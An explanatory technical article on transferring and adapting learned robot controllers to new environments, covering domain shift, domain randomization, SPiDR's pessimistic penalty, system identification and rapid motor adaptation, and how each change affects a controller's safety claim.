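# Adapting learned robot controllers to new environments, and checking that their safety rules still hold

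## What a safety claim about a learned controller depends on

A learned controller (or policy) is a function that turns a robot's observations into motor commands. It is usually a neural network, and engineers train it on data instead of writing it by hand. Learned controllers can operate robot arms, legged and wheeled robots, and drones. Some are small networks that read a few sensors. Others are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

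Engineers seldom train a controller in exactly the place where it will work. They train it in a simulator and then run it on a robot, or train it in one building and install it in another. They often adapt it too, which means changing the controller, or an estimate it relies on, to suit the new conditions. Usually someone has already checked that the robot is safe, but they checked the old controller in the old conditions. How much of that check still applies depends on what it established.

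### The control loop and the two ways of training

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, the controller computes a command from the measurements, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that each action changes both the surroundings and the observations available for the next decision. They also distinguish execution from training, which changes the network's weights. During execution, new observations can change the robot's next action even though the weights stay the same.

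Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

x(t+1) = x(t) + [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε]·δ

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, joint angles), u(x) is the command that the network computes, B describes how commands act on the state, F describes how the state changes by itself, ε is a disturbance from some stated range, and δ is the length of a time step. The controller is only the u(x) term. Friction, payload and motor strength affect F and B, which together make up the dynamics. The equation also assumes that the controller receives the true state, whereas a real robot has only sensor measurements.

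Training takes two main forms. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the network learns to reproduce the expert's command for each observation. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to increase the expected total reward.

When a controller learns by imitation, a small early error takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next command is likely to be worse still. Another survey titled *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) restates a bound by Ross and Bagnell. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, the extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. If the expert also labels states that the network reaches, the bound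 grows only in proportion to T, multiplied by a constant that reflects the cost of recovering from one wrong action.

Reinforcement learning lets the network practise in the states its own actions lead to. But as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, optimizing a reward by trial gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Either way, training produces a controller that has performed well under the training conditions, and any stronger claim needs a separate argument.

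### Four ways in which a domain can shift

A domain is the set of conditions a controller works in: the physics, the sensor inputs, the situations it encounters and the task. The source domain is where engineers trained and checked the controller, and the target domain is where it will work. A domain shift is any difference between the two that changes what the robot senses or what its commands do. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns against treating even the difference between a simulator and the real world as a single gap, because it consists of many small ones. Sorting these gaps into four groups is useful for safety purposes.

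A shift in dynamics changes what a command does. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team describe a hypothetical fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the approach and grasp look correct, but the pulls stall because the drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacked. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists other causes of such shifts, including motor delay, friction, the inertia of objects and backlash (play between gear teeth). It rates these as harder to eliminate than geometric errors such as wrong joint limits, which careful modelling can often reduce.

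A shift in observations changes the sensor readings for the same scene. A drone that relies on a depth camera may get holes in its depth image when it faces a glass wall.

The situations a robot faces can change even when the physics and sensors stay the same. A warehouse robot trained in empty aisles may have to work among people, or start from a loading bay that was not in its training.

The task shifts when the definition of success changes. For example, training may have rewarded an arm for pushing a peg to the right depth, when the factory needs a joint that holds. The arm can then perform exactly as trained and still make joints that fail.

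Each group needs its own test. For dynamics, the Shanghai AI Laboratory team recommend replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the hardware, then comparing the responses. For observations, they compare sensor readings for matched states and measure the delay. Testing situations requires breaking results down by condition, and testing the task requires checking recorded successes against what physically happened. All of these tests need logs that record more than "succeeded" or "failed".

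Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same division a formal basis. They factor the probability of one step of interaction into

p(s)·p(o|s)·p(a|s,o)·p(s′|s,a)·p(r|s,a,s′)

where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Four of the factors correspond to the four groups: p(s), which they treat as the distribution of starting states, to situations, p(o|s) to observations, p(s′|s,a) to dynamics and p(r|s,a,s′) to the task. The remaining factor, p(a|s,o), belongs to the controller, and it can change without any retraining, for instance when engineers round the weights to lower precision or move the network to other hardware.

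The borders between types of change are partly conventional. Wibowo and colleagues count a repainted table as a change in the starting state and a moved camera as a change in observation, though the network receives both as altered pixels.

How well a controller tolerates one kind of change is a poor guide to how well it tolerates another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robot hand. A method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% under a hard change of colours and 16% under a hard change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89%, 32% and 51% of the time, so PIE-G did better under the colour change and SGQN under the camera change. (The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off plotted curves.) In a simulated running task, noise on the observations reduced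 a controller's return by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size on its actions reduced it by 34%, although equal noise may not be an equally severe disturbance. A controller that has learned to tolerate slippery floors through domain randomization (training across many randomly varied simulations) may still fail when someone remounts its camera.

Shifts can also mask one another. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the image, so the robot still appears to be on the left in 70% of the first images. The two changes can't be detected from those images, at least until the robot moves.

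### The form of every safety claim

However they word it, people who claim that a learned controller is safe are claiming something of this form: *this controller, with these dynamics, started in this region, meets this requirement.*

In formal verification, all four parts of the safety claim are explicit. Kresse and colleagues start with a controller, a model of the dynamics, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. They then compute a set that contains every state the robot could pass through in a given number of steps, though it may also contain states the robot could not reach. They certify the controller if this set contains no unsafe states. If the set stops growing as steps are added, the certificate covers unlimited time.

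Because the computation overestimates what the robot might do, a controller that fails certification may still be safe. A successful certification carries over to the real robot provided that the model includes every movement the real robot could make. A new floor or a heavier payload can break that condition even if the network is unchanged.

The dynamics in a safety claim have to include the sensors. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) studies a robot that crosses a room using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and includes the LiDAR readings in the system's state alongside the robot's own state. It also fixes the requirement and searches for the starting states from which the robot meets it. A safety claim therefore has to specify the starting region, because the same robot can be safe when it starts on one side of a room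 and unsafe when it starts on the other.

The simplest requirement is that the robot avoid certain states. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) sets a stricter one, that from every starting state the robot reach its goal at a set time and stay within a safe set at every step until then. Requirements about sequences of events can be written in a notation called temporal logic. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

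All of these requirements concern the whole loop. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish checking a network by itself from checking it together with the dynamics. A proof that a network outputs "brake" whenever an obstacle is near covers only the network, and as Kresse and colleagues note, a car may already be going too fast for braking to help.

A change to any of the four parts can invalidate the claim. Adaptation replaces the controller, and shifts in dynamics or observations change the dynamics part. New situations can put the robot outside the starting region, and a new task can add a new requirement.

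*Case Study* (2019) verified neural network controllers that steered a small racing car by LiDAR, then tested them on a real car. With every reflective surface covered, the car was safe in roughly 90% of runs, and LiDAR faults caused the remaining crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, it crashed more often because the laser beams bounced away and the LiDAR returned false distances. The proofs assumed that the LiDAR worked, so these crashes did not show a mistake in them. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), fitted a noise model to real scans and trained a second network to filter out the noise, then checked the car's safety for one range of starting positions at a time. Its safety claim therefore depends on the sensor faults found in those scans. This is better than assuming no faults, but another corridor may produce different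 ones.

### One braking rule on two floors

Take a wheeled robot that moves at 2 m/s, needs 0.1 s to react, and follows the rule "brake when an obstacle is 0.6 m away". On a level floor, with the wheels braking at the limit of their grip, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction coefficient and g = 9.81 m/s².

With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot needs 0.20 m to react and 0.34 m to brake, so it stops after 0.54 m, 6 cm short of the obstacle. With a coefficient of 0.2, perhaps on polished or wet tiles, braking alone takes 1.02 m and the total is 1.22 m. The robot follows the rule in both cases, but in the second it hits the obstacle at about 1.56 m/s, with about 60% of its kinetic energy left.

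The number 0.6 contains assumptions that the rule does not mention. At this speed and reaction time, it works only if friction exceeds about 0.51. On the good floor, it works only if the reaction takes no longer than 0.13 s, so an extra camera delay of 40 ms would be enough to cause a collision. Each part of the safety claim can fail in this way, with everything else left as it was on the good floor:

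| Part that changes | Change | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.54 m | 0.60 m | Stops |
| Dynamics (floor) | Friction falls to 0.2 | 1.22 m | 0.60 m | Hits at 1.56 m/s |
| Dynamics (sensor) | Range readings 10 cm too long | 0.54 m | 0.50 m | Hits at 0.68 m/s |
| Starting region | A person steps out 0.4 m ahead | 0.54 m | 0.40 m | Hits at 1.28 m/s |
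| Requirement | Robot must stop 0.2 m short | 0.74 m | 0.60 m | Stops, but too close |
| Controller | Adapted version drives at 2.5 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.60 m | Hits at 1.46 m/s |

### Three questions that people confuse

Asking whether a controller is still safe after an adaptation can mean asking whether it still obeys the old rule, whether that rule is right for the new domain, or whether the robot is safe there.

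The robot crashed on the slippery floor even though it followed its braking rule, because the rule was wrong for that floor. A test that checked only whether the robot followed the rule would have passed it. Now suppose that engineers retrain the controller for that floor, and it learns to approach obstacles at 1 m/s and brake at 0.4 m. It needs only 0.36 m to stop, so it never hits anything, but it would fail the same test because it breaks the old rule every time. Correcting the rule would not be enough to make the robot safe either. If engineers raised the braking distance to 1.22 m, the robot could follow the new rule perfectly and still reverse off a loading dock, a danger that the rule doesn't cover.

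The three questions require different evidence. Engineers can check whether the new controller obeys the rule by comparing its commands with the rule, and old logs or the old simulator may be enough for that. They can check whether the rule is right by measuring properties of the new domain, such as the friction of the floor, before the controller exists. Only the question of whether the robot is safe requires evidence from the whole loop, with the new controller running in the new domain.

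Safety rules come in four kinds, and a figure like 0.6 m can appear in any of them. Distilled rules are readable rules, decision trees or programs that engineers fit to imitate a trained network, so they describe the network as it was at the time of fitting. A safety filter checks each command and changes any that would lead to danger. It needs a model of the dynamics to predict where a command leads, and it often uses a control barrier function, which is a function of the state that the filter keeps from falling below zero. An alarm threshold is a limit on a measured quantity, and a monitor stops the robot or calls a person when the quantity passes that limit. Engineers usually set the threshold using data from the source domain. A proof about the network shows mathematically that the network, alone or in its control loop, meets a stated requirement, but it covers only the weights, model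 and starting states used in the proof.

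## Preparing a controller without data from the new environment

Engineers often can't collect data in the target domain before the robot starts work there, because they have no access to the site or because the robot's first mistakes would be too dangerous. They can instead use zero-shot transfer, which means training the controller on a wide variety of conditions, in the hope that some resemble the target domain, and installing it without changing its weights. An advantage for safety is that any proof about the network alone still holds, because the network is the same, although a claim about the whole control loop still depends on the target domain.

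### Domain randomization step by step

When the training takes place in a simulator, the usual method is domain randomization. It has four steps:

1. Engineers list the properties they are unsure of, such as friction, payload and motor strength, and choose a range for each. The ranges, with a probability for each value, form a distribution μ, which is their best guess about the real robot.
2. The training program draws one value for each property. These values, written together as ξ, define one simulated environment. The program draws many such environments.
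3. A single controller practises in all of them at once, and the program adjusts its weights to increase the average reward.
4. Engineers copy the finished weights onto the real robot.

*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid robot company Figure, describes a low-level movement controller that was trained in more than 200,000 parallel environments and then transferred directly to the robots.

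The hard choice is the width of the ranges. Take the braking robot again, which needs 0.1 s to react and starts to brake 0.6 m from an obstacle. If its engineers draw friction coefficients between 0.5 and 0.7, the controller can learn to drive at about 2 m/s, but it never practises on anything like a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2. If they widen the range to 0.2–0.8, the controller does practise there. But if it can't tell the floors apart, it has to drive at no more than 1.35 m/s on every floor to be sure of stopping, which makes it about a third slower on dry floors that never needed the caution. (A controller with a memory could work out the friction from its recent movements and avoid some of this loss.)

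Training with a wide range of simulator parameters doesn't guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained controllers for a simulated race car with a throttle parameter drawn from a range that was widened in stages from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. It then tested each controller in a more realistic simulator, which included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that the training simulator lacked. The car exceeded its safety limit at every width, probably because no throttle setting reproduces the effect of a sliding tyre.

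### Why a safe average can hide an unsafe robot

To include safety in training, engineers can score harm separately from the reward. This second score, the cost, might add 1 for every collision. The controller π should then solve

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, C the expected total cost and d a budget that the engineers set. Both totals give less weight to later steps, multiplying each step by a further factor γ just below 1. This is a constrained decision problem (in full, a constrained Markov decision process). Keeping the scores separate means that no amount of reward can buy extra collisions beyond the budget. But the budget limits an expected total, so a controller can satisfy it and still have some bad runs.

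Domain randomization replaces both J and C with their averages over the simulated environments. Suppose a dry floor and a wet floor are equally likely, and the budget is 10. A controller with a cost of 0 on the dry floor and 18 on the wet one has an average cost of 9, which is within the budget. But the real robot runs on only one of these floors. If that floor is wet, the robot's cost is 18, almost twice the budget, even though the simulator modelled the wet floor perfectly.

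Engineers could instead require the controller to stay within budget in every simulated environment, which would rule this one out. Robust optimization methods take this approach. According to As and colleagues, these methods provide proofs of safety but are hard to scale up and to fit into existing training software.

Checking every simulated environment still fails if all of them are wrong in the same way. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses once between "fast" and "slow", then stays permanently in one of two conditions. In the risky condition it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and in the idle condition it gets neither. In every simulator, "fast" leads to the risky condition with probability 0.6 and "slow" with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the risky condition has a total discounted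 cost of 9, and the budget is 5.4.

| Choice | Cost in every simulator | Real cost | Within the budget of 5.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.4 | 6.3 | Only in simulation |
| Slow | 4.5 | 5.4 | In both |

Training picks "fast" because it earns more reward and just fits the budget in simulation. The simulators are identical, so sampling more of them would not reveal the error. Even a small error can cause a violation, because training pushes the controller up to the limit.

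### How SPiDR adds a safety margin

As and colleagues developed SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) to add a margin for such errors. They start from a bound on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ average C_sim(π) + [γL/(1−γ)] · average D(s,a)

The first term is the cost that ordinary domain randomization already measures. In the second, D(s,a) is the mismatch between a simulator and reality when the robot takes action a in state s. As and colleagues measure it by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The factor γ/(1−γ) accounts for the effect of an error at one step on all later steps. The averages are taken over the simulators, and D is also averaged over the states and actions that the controller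 encounters in them.

In the example of the fast and slow choices, D is 0.1 at the moment of choice and zero afterwards. That moment has a weight of one tenth in the discounted total, so the average mismatch is 0.01. L is 10, so the multiplier is 90 and the second term is 0.9. The bound is 6.3 for "fast" and 5.4 for "slow", which are exactly the real costs. Only "slow" fits the budget.

Because the mismatch is averaged over the states the controller visits, the controller can reduce the second term by staying away from states where the simulators are poor. SPiDR encourages this by charging for mismatch at each step. In its ideal form, it replaces the cost c with

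c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + K · max D(s,a)

where the maximum is over all simulators in the chosen range and K is a constant that depends on γ and L. Training then proceeds as before, with c̃ in place of c and the same budget d.

As and colleagues prove that any controller that solves this penalized problem also keeps the real cost within the budget d. The largest mismatch is at least as big as the average one, so the average penalized cost is at least as big as the right-hand side of the bound, which is at least as big as the real cost. The theorem assumes that some controller can meet the penalized budget. If none can, engineers need a better simulator or a safe way to learn on the real robot.

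Computing c̃ requires data from the real robot, since both D and L depend on it. SPiDR instead uses the disagreement among simulators. Given the same state and action, n simulators, each with randomly drawn properties, predict the next state. The program computes the variance of their predictions for each component of the state (position, speed and so on) and adds the variances to get v(s,a). Its training cost is c + λ·v, where λ is a weight the engineers choose.

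Suppose the braking robot's floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6 in one simulator and 0.2 in another. If the robot brakes as hard as it can from 2 m/s, its speed after 0.1 s is 1.41 m/s in the first simulator and 1.80 m/s in the second, and v is about 0.04. If it brakes gently enough that neither floor lets it slip, the two predictions agree and v is zero. The penalty therefore favours a controller that brakes early and gently, which also works on a wet floor.

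The full algorithm changes only one part of domain randomization:

1. Draw N environments for practice, and for each one a further group of n simulators.
2. At every step, let the controller choose an action and let the practice environment carry it out.
3. Have the n simulators predict the result of the same action from the same state, and compute v.
4. Record c + λ·v as the cost of that step.
5. Pass the recorded steps to any standard method for constrained reinforcement learning, with budget d.

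In three simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that eight simulators per group were enough to keep the safety cost within its limit, and that using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers the ideal penalty, but the algorithm uses λ·v. The guarantee therefore reaches the real robot only if λ·v is at least as large as the true mismatch term. As and colleagues connect the two with a second result. With high probability, the largest mismatch is at most

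C₁·v + C₂·ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε limits how far reality, and each simulator, may be from the average of all the simulators. Adding simulators does nothing to reduce the ε term, and v doesn't measure it. Widening the ranges can increase it, because the most extreme simulators then lie further from the average.

The result also assumes that ε is finite. As and colleagues measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the real robot can move in a way that the simulators, taken together, rule out. They also assume that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount, and justify this by the noise in real systems. But constant noise adds about the same penalty everywhere, so it does not steer the controller away from states where the simulators are wrong.

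The hardest case is an effect that every simulator omits. If every simulator sets the braking robot's reaction time to 0.1 s, and the real camera adds 40 ms, their predictions will differ because of friction but not because of the delay, so v will not reflect the delay. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, that delay was enough to cause a collision.

The penalty can still help with effects the simulators omit, either by luck or because risky states tend to be difficult in several ways at once. In the simulated race-car task, where the training simulators all lacked tyre forces, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within budget. Disagreement about the throttle probably led the controller to drive more slowly, which also reduces sliding. As and colleagues found that the average penalty was larger than the difference between training cost and test cost in all six of their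 simulated tasks, though only just for a walking humanoid. They could make this comparison only because they had built the test environment themselves and could measure the test cost, which is unknown for a new robot.

The mathematics also covers only one of the four groups of domain shift. It assumes that the real environment differs from the simulators only in its dynamics, and that the reward, cost and starting states are the same. In one test, As and colleagues gave the controller small greyscale images of a cart balancing a pole, and the controller stayed within budget when the dynamics changed. However, the program computed the penalty from the true state during training, and they did not change the camera.

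### Two real robots

As and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles, and a motion-capture system tracked its position. Each controller had five trials. Domain randomization had met the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real car, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also did better at the task because its controller was more cautious, while the domain-randomized car often overshot the goal.

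The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards and sideways and to turn. Each step with a joint beyond 75% of either limit of its range added 1 to a total that had to stay within a set budget, since extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall or damage. Each controller had ten trials. SPiDR again stayed within budget, and domain randomization did not. Both lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to the robot, so the extra safety did not obviously make walking worse. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm.

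They also tested RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe training. It followed the commands in 12% of trials (±4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. But RAMU was trained in a single simulated environment with its default settings, and As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomization caused most of its failures. The comparison between SPiDR and domain randomization is fairer because they differ mainly in the penalty.

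The trials are too few to establish a low fall rate. If a controller completes ten out of ten without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Certifying a simulator-trained controller statistically requires many more runs, or a way to combine real runs with simulated ones.

To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend using simulation to find a range of values that make the penalty about as large as the cost. Engineers then start on the real robot with the largest value and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, As and colleagues tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 gave good driving within budget. If the first value is large enough, the robot is safe from its first run, and later runs only improve performance. But engineers have to judge from experience whether it is large enough. The final, better-performing controller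 depends on measurements from the target domain, so it isn't strictly zero-shot.

### Training on data from many places

The other way to prepare a controller is to train it on recordings from as many places as possible. In household work, the variety of rooms and objects is often a bigger problem than the physics, and a short list of ranges can't describe that variety.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company (not the similarly named Shanghai team), measured the effect of this variety by removing parts of the training data for its π0.5 model. With the full data, the robot followed instructions in 94% of tests outside its training distribution. Without the data that other robots had collected in many different environments, it did so in 33%. The success rate within the training distribution also fell, from 83% to 57%, so the variety helped with familiar cases too.

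Figure tested a similar idea on a larger scale in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and linked to Figure's account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 is a network that controls a whole humanoid robot. Figure first trained it on Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour, and then on examples of tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

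Figure collected those examples in other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules of the trial. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the task data, and the robot used the sofas and beds already in each home. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the network in all 30 homes. The robot had to complete the whole task, for example by putting all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket in at most one minute per toy. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

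By these rules the robot succeeded in 56% of trials. To find out how much Index contributed, Figure trained a second network with the same design and task examples but random starting weights, and it succeeded in 9%. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the raw count for Helix 2.5 as 237 successes in 420 attempts, and the second network's success rate as 8.3%. Results also varied by task, with NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026) reporting 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys.

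This is good evidence that broad training data helps a robot cope with unfamiliar homes, since the two networks differed only in their training on Index. However, the tasks and the robot's body were the same as in training, so the trial tested only a shift in surroundings and objects. The figures come from the company and, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, have not had independent peer review. Such results are still unusual. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, says that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and that people should not assume transfer unless a demonstration shows it.

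None of these percentages measures safety. The 183 failed attempts may include slow folding, missed toys and moments when a person had to stop the robot, and the success rate does not separate them. Safety interventions therefore ended at most 183 of the 420 attempts. The robot could also have knocked against a lamp during a successful attempt without anyone counting it. To learn how safe the robot was, Figure would need to score harm separately from success, as in a constrained decision problem.

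Broad data also makes it harder to state a safety claim. With domain randomization, engineers can write down the ranges and ask whether the new floor lies inside them. Recordings from many homes have no such defined limits, so engineers have no simple way to tell whether the next home is similar enough to the training data before the robot enters it.

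## Adapting a controller with data from the new environment

Once a robot can record data in the target domain, engineers can use the data to correct the simulator, update an estimate that the controller takes as input while it runs, make real and simulated images look alike to the controller, or continue training the controller on the robot itself. Each method can make the robot much better at its task, but each also changes at least one part of the safety claim. This is true even of updating the estimate, which leaves the network's weights unchanged.

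### Correcting the simulator

System identification means adjusting a simulator's physical parameters until the simulated robot moves like the real one. The data for this adjustment come from movements designed to expose errors in the model, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls excitation trajectories. Engineers then retrain the controller in the corrected simulator and install it with its new weights fixed.

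Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a version for legged robots called PACE:

1. They hang the robot in the air so that its legs swing freely, and command all the joints to move back and forth for 20–60 s, slowly at first and then faster.
2. They create 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters, and send them the same commands.
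3. They score each copy by its average error, ℓ = (1/k)·Σ‖q_real − q_sim‖², where q stands for the joint angles and k is the number of recorded moments.
4. A search algorithm tries new parameters near the best-scoring ones, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the error stops falling. This takes 10–24 hours.

Each joint has four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in its measured angle), and the robot has one command delay, so a 12-joint robot has 49 parameters. Bjelonic and colleagues then trained walking controllers without randomizing these parameters, though they still varied pushes, terrain and ground friction. The controllers transferred to three four-legged robots without further training.

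A close fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. If the gains of the motor controllers are also unknown, multiplying the inertia, damping and gains by the same factor gives exactly the same movement. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming the gains are known. Even so, the inertia they fitted for one hip joint was about four times what the rotor and the motor's firmware would account for, probably because the fitted value also includes other effects. Such a value can predict movements like the recorded ones but still mislead someone who uses it in a proof about much faster movements.

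The method also corrects only what the recordings contain. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a robot whose controller was trained with identified motor parameters walked 1.64 m in seven-second runs, while the baseline controller kept turning and made less progress. But the researchers had to halve the scale of the measured turning speed before either controller could run on the robot, because of sensor noise that the motor model did not include. PACE likewise gives no information about the floor, since the feet never touch it.

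Engineers can add a learned correction to a simulator for effects that its equations leave out, such as changes in a motor as it warms up. The predicted next state is then f_sim(s,a) + g(s,a), where f_sim is the simulator's prediction and g is a network trained on its error. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a learned dynamics model with about 30 minutes of real data for each new condition, then fine-tunes the controller on movements that the model predicts. The original controller failed every trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on oiled plastic. The adapted controllers succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the plastic. With so few trials, their true failure rates could still be as high as 66% with the payload and 45% on the plastic, at the 95% confidence level.

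System identification changes both the controller and the model of the dynamics in the safety claim, although the real dynamics stay the same. An old proof therefore covers neither the retrained network nor the corrected simulator, but the better model is a good starting point for a new proof. The model also becomes less accurate over time. Bjelonic and colleagues use one set of parameters for several robots of the same type, and warn that wear and differences in firmware may leave small errors.

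### Updating an estimate while the weights stay fixed

Collecting minutes of data can be dangerous when the robot can't yet walk in the new place. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) argued in *RMA* that a four-legged robot without a suitable controller would fall often and damage itself before it had recorded enough. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, needs only the last half second of movement. It uses the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement, which depends on the load, the ground and the strength of the motors.

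Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that a real robot could not measure directly: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these numbers, written e, into eight numbers z. The controller π then computes the command a from the state x, the previous command and z:

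z = μ(e),  a = π(x, a_previous, z)

Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to hold whatever helps the robot to walk.

In the second phase, both networks stay fixed while another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and commands. Kumar and colleagues had the simulated robot walk with the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, and paired the resulting movements with the correct z. They did this because nearly all walks that use the correct z go well, and the module has to learn to recover from its own mistakes. An imitating network improves in much the same way when an expert labels the states it reaches.

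On the real robot, the controller issues 100 commands per second and the module updates its estimate of z ten times per second, without changing any weights. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% without the module and 62.4% for a controller trained by ordinary domain randomization. With the true z it succeeded 76.2% of the time, only 2.7 percentage points more than with the estimate. When a network estimated the 17 physical values instead of z, success fell to 56.5%, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that recovering the exact physics is difficult and unnecessary.

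More recent work has returned to estimating physical values, but fewer of them. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate the range, resting position and torque limit of each joint, along with the mass of the robot's trunk. The estimates settle within about 0.4 s of a change, and the controller's weights stay fixed. They tested a Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot, ten times in each condition. A trial failed if the robot fell or any joint turned faster than 15 radians per second.

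| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% |

When its front right leg was limited to 30% of its range, the robot used that leg as a crutch and swung the other front leg forward. The gains were large, but half the trials with the heavier payload still failed.

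Physical estimates are easier for people to interpret than the eight numbers RMA uses, which have no direct physical meaning. For example, an engineer can compare an estimated payload of 6 kg with the range used in training. According to *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a related method, Bridging Adaptivity and Safety, uses its estimates of payload, balance and friction both to walk and to assess safety.

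### Why fixed weights do not mean a fixed controller

Online estimation changes the controller part of the safety claim, even though the weights stay the same. The claim is about the commands that the robot receives in each state, and those depend on the estimate z. For any one value of z, π is a fixed rule for turning states into commands. When z changes, the rule changes too, and the same state produces a different command.

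Kumar and colleagues recorded such a change when their robot, with plastic on its feet, walked onto oiled plastic. As it began to slip, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted, and they stayed at their new levels while the ground was slippery. The robot then returned to roughly its earlier rhythm, but with higher torque at the knee. A proof about the commands it used on dry ground would not cover those it used on the oiled plastic.

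Suppose the braking robot, which brakes 0.6 m from an obstacle, estimates the friction of the floor and drives as fast as that estimate allows. An estimate of 0.6 permits 2.13 m/s and an estimate of 0.2 permits 1.35 m/s. The robot now has a different speed limit for every estimate, and whether it can stop depends on both the estimate and the real floor:

| Real friction | Estimate 0.6 (2.13 m/s) | Estimate 0.2 (1.35 m/s) |
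|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Stops after 0.60 m | Stops after 0.29 m |
| 0.2 | Needs 1.37 m, hits at 1.74 m/s | Stops after 0.60 m |

The robot passes if engineers check only the two cases where the friction estimate is correct. It fails when it drives from a dry floor onto a wet one and the estimate is still 0.6. If the estimate takes half a second to update, the robot travels more than a metre before the update. The update may take longer, because a wheel rolling at a steady speed gives little information about how well it would grip in an emergency stop.

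A safety claim for this kind of controller must therefore cover wrong and late estimates. Engineers can try to prove that the robot is safe for every combination of estimate and real condition, which would rule out the example above. Alternatively, they can put a limit on the estimate's error and delay and leave a margin for both. They could also treat the recent movements as part of the state, but for RMA this would replace 30 numbers with 2,100 (50 steps of 42 numbers each) and make the proof much harder.

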